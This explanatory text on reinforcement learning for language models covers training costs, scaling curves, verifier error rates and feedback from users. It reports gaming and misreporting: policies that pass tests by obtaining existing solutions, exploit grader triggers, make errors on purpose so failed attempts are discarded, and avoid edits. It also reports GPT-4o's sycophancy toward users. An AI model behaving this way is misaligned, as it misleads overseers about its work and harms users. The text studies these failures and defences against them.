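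*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives the costs of such a run. The company trained two models mainly on programming and other tasks that an agent completes over many steps. In each training step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 responses of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Human labels at $1.30 per response would have added about $33,000 to the cost of each step. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model and raised its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6. Sampling accounted for 43.8% of that cost, updates for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%.

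In runs like this, developers run short of computing power and problems at the right difficulty long before they run short of feedback. Errors in the check also matter more, because the policy has millions of attempts to find them.

### How results grow with computing power

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) measuring how results improve with longer training. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 maths problems and held out 1,000 of the problems for testing. The share of correct answers on those problems followed an S-shaped curve:

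$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used, $R_0$ the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and half the gain takes 2,000 GPU-hours. With $B = 1$, the pass rate is 40% after 2,000 hours, 52% after 8,000 and 58% after 32,000. With $B = 2$, it reaches 58% after 8,000 hours, but the ceiling is still 60%.

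A higher ceiling is therefore worth more to a developer with a large budget, and a steeper curve to one with a small budget. The researchers tested one change at a time:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More prompts per update | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A loss that keeps every token in the update | Higher ceiling |
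| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Leaving out prompts that are too easy or give no signal | Higher ceiling |
| Sampling and training in a continuous stream | Faster |
| Dividing advantages by their standard deviation, or not | Little difference |
| More responses to fewer prompts, with the same total | Little difference |

Two of these changes concern the correction for slightly old samples, which uses the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling. GRPO's usual loss drops a token whose ratio has moved too far from 1. CISPO, the loss that did best, only caps the ratio, so the token still contributes. The arithmetic in the last layer matters because sampling and training run on different software, which gives the same token slightly different probabilities. Rounding errors in that layer then distort the ratio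 even before the weights have changed.

But a setting's effect on the ceiling depends on the other settings. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put back one old setting at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they improved. More precise arithmetic, which had added 9 points on its own, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once it had the other improvements, though it still helped a larger model. Several of the settings apparently protect against the same instability, so one can make up for the lack of another.

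The curve is mainly useful for predicting the results of longer runs. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run, and it predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data. Three repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other, so smaller differences between methods may be noise. A short trial can be misleading without fitting the curve, because small batches and short responses look better at first and fall behind later.

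The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Longer runs repeated the same problems. Each pass took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours in most runs, so a 16,000-GPU-hour run used each problem about ten times. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, results on that collection kept improving after results on other maths tests had stalled.

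Studies from 2026 have tried the curve in other settings. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of computing power, which other developers have used. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both to the results, and continued training to step 350. The two fits were hard to tell apart over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, a run on maths problems alone followed the straight line more closely, while a run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for maths tests were reliable up to nearly twice the computing power used for the fit, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

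A fit to a short run can't determine the ceiling well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted only the rising part of the curve because its runs were too short to determine the ceiling. The ceiling can also vary with the amount of training on example solutions before reinforcement learning, as it does in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

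A model can also lose rare solutions while its pass rate rises, as happened in Kruszewski and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment. Cheng and colleagues tested for this by giving each model 1,024 attempts per problem. On maths tests, the trained models usually did better on the first attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts than the starting models. On a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the first-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Whether a trained model solves more or fewer problems in many attempts depends on whether training makes rare solutions more or less common.

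### Keeping problems at the right difficulty

As the policy improves, more problems become too easy for GRPO to learn from. Khatri and colleagues excluded groups of responses that all got the same score from each update. They also permanently removed any problem that the policy had solved in at least 90% of its attempts, since easy problems rarely became hard again. Xiaomi's developers also filtered out groups with identical scores, and kept sampling until the batch was full.

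Filtering prevents waste but uses up the supply of problems, so someone has to produce harder ones. Writing a new problem with a reliable check can take far more work than running the check. The code editor company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version and created harder ones during the run. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again. The program's existing tests are the verifier.

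Synthetic problems can be unsuitable for training even when a program can check them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a system that generates practice problems for theorems it hasn't yet proved, and in some rounds the problem generated for a theorem was unsuitable. The checks also need testing. For programming tasks that came with a known solution, Xiaomi's developers confirmed that the relevant tests failed before the solution was applied and passed afterward, and required the same outcome in eight repeated runs. They also had one agent attempt each task four times and a second agent look for correct attempts that failed the tests and incorrect attempts that passed.

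### How a flawed check limits repeated sampling

Even a small error rate can make a check unreliable on hard problems. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are correct, and the check passes all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it passes all 50 correct ones and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so nearly half the responses that pass are wrong. Sampling a million responses instead doesn't change this proportion.

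The table shows the share of passing responses that are correct for other rates.

| Correct before checking | 5% of wrong responses pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

Rejecting correct responses is usually less harmful than accepting wrong ones. If no wrong response can pass, the developer only has to sample more. But if the check in the first example also rejected half the correct responses, only 25 of them would pass alongside the same 48 wrong ones, and the correct share would fall to 34%.

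Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, a program that had passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling would let them catch up.

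The researchers also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and treated computing power as free. The best limit was often below ten attempts. When the penalty was greater than 1, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

More attempts can hurt because the model soon finishes the easy problems, and a passing response is most likely to be wrong on the hard ones that remain. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, and 5% of wrong responses pass. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1, and no answer 0. The average value per problem is highest, at 0.36, when the developer allows up to four attempts. With up to 100 attempts it falls to 0.12, because the model returns an answer to nearly every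 hard problem and 83% of those answers are wrong.

The rate of these errors depends on what the verifier checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that match maths answers rarely pass a wrong one, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting. On general science questions, they reject between 42% and 65%. Software tests more often pass wrong work. For 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, an automated search found a faulty code change that passed the tests.

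Judge models also tend to pass too many wrong answers. On 500 maths problems, one judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If only 5% of the answers were correct, about 12% of the answers it passed would be correct. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones.

### Random errors and errors the policy can learn

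Stroebl and colleagues point out that the limit on resampling also applies when a developer uses the filtered responses as training data. In the 5% example, rejection sampling fine-tuning would start from a dataset in which half the solutions are wrong. Reinforcement learning can do better if the verifier's errors are random, because correct responses then still score higher on average than wrong ones, so training makes them more likely. Once half the policy's responses are correct, 95% of the responses that pass the verifier are correct.

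The average difference in score between a correct and a wrong response is

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

where FP is the share of wrong responses that pass and FN the share of correct ones that fail. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that random errors mainly slow learning as long as $J$ is positive. If FP is 5% and FN is 10%, $J$ is 0.85 and learning takes about 18% longer. At $J = 0$ a pass carries no information and learning stops, and below zero the policy gets worse. Their experiments with programming tasks confirmed the boundary at zero.

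Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in the scores. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the scores were right. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the scores were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict.

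The outcome changes if the check always passes the same kinds of wrong response. Suppose again that 5% of responses are correct and about 5% are wrong but pass, this time because they share some feature that the check wrongly accepts. Both groups always get the same score, so the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The policy can then end up passing every check while only 51% of its responses are correct. If the shared feature is easier to learn than the task, or works on every problem, training may do worse than that.

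*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by adding flaws to the check for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a sound check but fell to 0.6% when the check also passed wrong answers containing a certain word. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A third flaw worked only half the time, and the policy never learned to use it. The check's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly, because they depended on how often the policy produced the trigger by chance and how much it gained by doing so.

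Some consistent errors do little damage because the policy can't exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied MBPP's original tests, which pass some incorrect programs. Training on these tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but Gupta and Joshi report that it left accuracy on new tasks almost unchanged. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps.

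A check that is accurate at the start can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge model without reference answers that passed 32% of a weak model's wrong responses and 83% of a strong model's. The comparison took place outside training, but it is a reason to remeasure a check's error rate on the policy's latest responses.

Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. In one of these studies, random rewards raised a Qwen model's maths score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards helped other model families little or made them worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. One possibility is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was good.

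### When models learn to pass the check instead of doing the task

Reward hacking is when a policy raises its score without doing the task as intended. Developers repeatedly encountered it in large training runs in 2025 and 2026. Xiaomi's developers found that their models sometimes passed programming tests by obtaining an existing solution instead of working one out. Cursor reports that training on many synthetic tasks led to unexpected reward hacking. A more capable policy finds more ways to pass without doing the task, and a larger collection of tasks contains more flawed checks that can be exploited.

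Models can also learn to hack from their training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers first trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which involved hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting the examples by real success instead of by score prevented this.

Xiaomi put much of its effort into closing loopholes before training. The developers removed traces of the solutions from the tasks and restricted network access. They then had an agent search every task for remaining ways to cheat, fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found nothing more. Many of the loopholes the agent found had never appeared in training. During the run, the developers kept auditing the policy's work and gave a score of zero to any response that a grading model confirmed as a hack.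 Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of responses throughout, though that figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

Comparing the responses that passed also helped. For most programming tasks, a grading model examined a group of attempts together, ranked the successful ones by quality and shifted credit towards the better ones. When the developers tested this on the smaller model, training without the comparisons led to rapidly longer responses, improvement that was hard to sustain, and more workarounds that made programs likelier to pass but harder to maintain. With the comparisons, the pass rate kept improving up to step 52, and the changes to the code were smaller and more precise.

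Such grading cost about $330,000 for the larger model, or 12.7% of $2.6 million. It also brings back the gap between labels and queries, because the grading model's rankings are a stand-in for the judgement of someone who has to maintain the code.

Other remedies have had mixed results. A more accurate verifier often helps less than hoped. One that classified answers far better than a standard maths checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another system used a small model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding 6% to the time per step. Both fixes mainly recover correct answers that the rules had rejected.

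Learnable errors are harder to fix. Researchers searched for inputs that deceived one judge model, then retrained it on them. This prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found more inputs that deceived the retrained judge. In the arithmetic tests, alternating the flawed check with a perfect one every ten steps let the policy recover from a plateau. Preventing collapse required using the perfect check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against learnable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

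### Learning from accepted code suggestions

Users' reactions are also plentiful and easy to collect, and they cover many tasks that no program can check. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor used these reactions in 2025 to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. When it shows a suggestion, the programmer either presses a key to accept it or carries on without it.

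The developers wanted fewer unwanted suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A policy that maximizes this reward shows a suggestion only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. It does this without a separate model to predict acceptance. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, since otherwise the policy could get more reward by making small, obvious ones.

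The training uses a policy gradient, which needs reactions to the current policy's suggestions. A checker can judge a new response at once, but here the developers have to release each version of the model to users and wait for their reactions. Releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, because $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, which was the goal. The acceptance rate measures this directly, but it is weaker evidence that the accepted code was better.

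Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) reports that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small compared with those from training on verifiers, and the signal is so noisy that training needs very large batches. But the developers don't have to simulate the user, which is the hardest part of creating a realistic training task.

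Composer also exploited flaws in how Cursor turned reactions into scores. At first, the developers discarded attempts that contained a certain kind of error, and the model learned to make that error on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers changed the reward after noticing that it was editing less and less. They argue that hacking is easier to notice with real users than with a benchmark, since users complain when the work isn't done, though this applies only to failures that users can see.

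### When approval is the wrong target

Users can't always tell when an answer is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

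OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy partly to user feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The account doesn't include a measurement of how much each change contributed.

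A new signal can have this effect without being wrong very often. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by one point and raises its user rating by two. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main reward a weight of $1-w$, flattery changes the total by $2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$, so it goes from lowering the total to raising it once the ratings have more than a third of the weight.

This kind of bias affects training more when there are more ratings. Suppose 70% of users approve of a helpful answer and 72% approve of a less helpful one that flatters them. With 100 ratings of each, the difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, which is too large to reliably detect the preference for flattery. With a million ratings of each, the standard error is 0.06 points, and training can follow the preference reliably. Ratings are labels if the developer's goal is immediate approval. A developer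 who wants to help people is using them as a stand-in, and collecting more of them doesn't correct for what they leave out.

OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The model did well in tests with a small group of users, but those tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, much the same reactions that had gone into training. OpenAI's other tests didn't measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics look good.

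OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what the company wants, but it takes longer to observe and produces fewer judgements. Cursor expects a similar change as its agents take on longer tasks, with users responding every few hours instead of within the hour and judging a finished piece of work each time.
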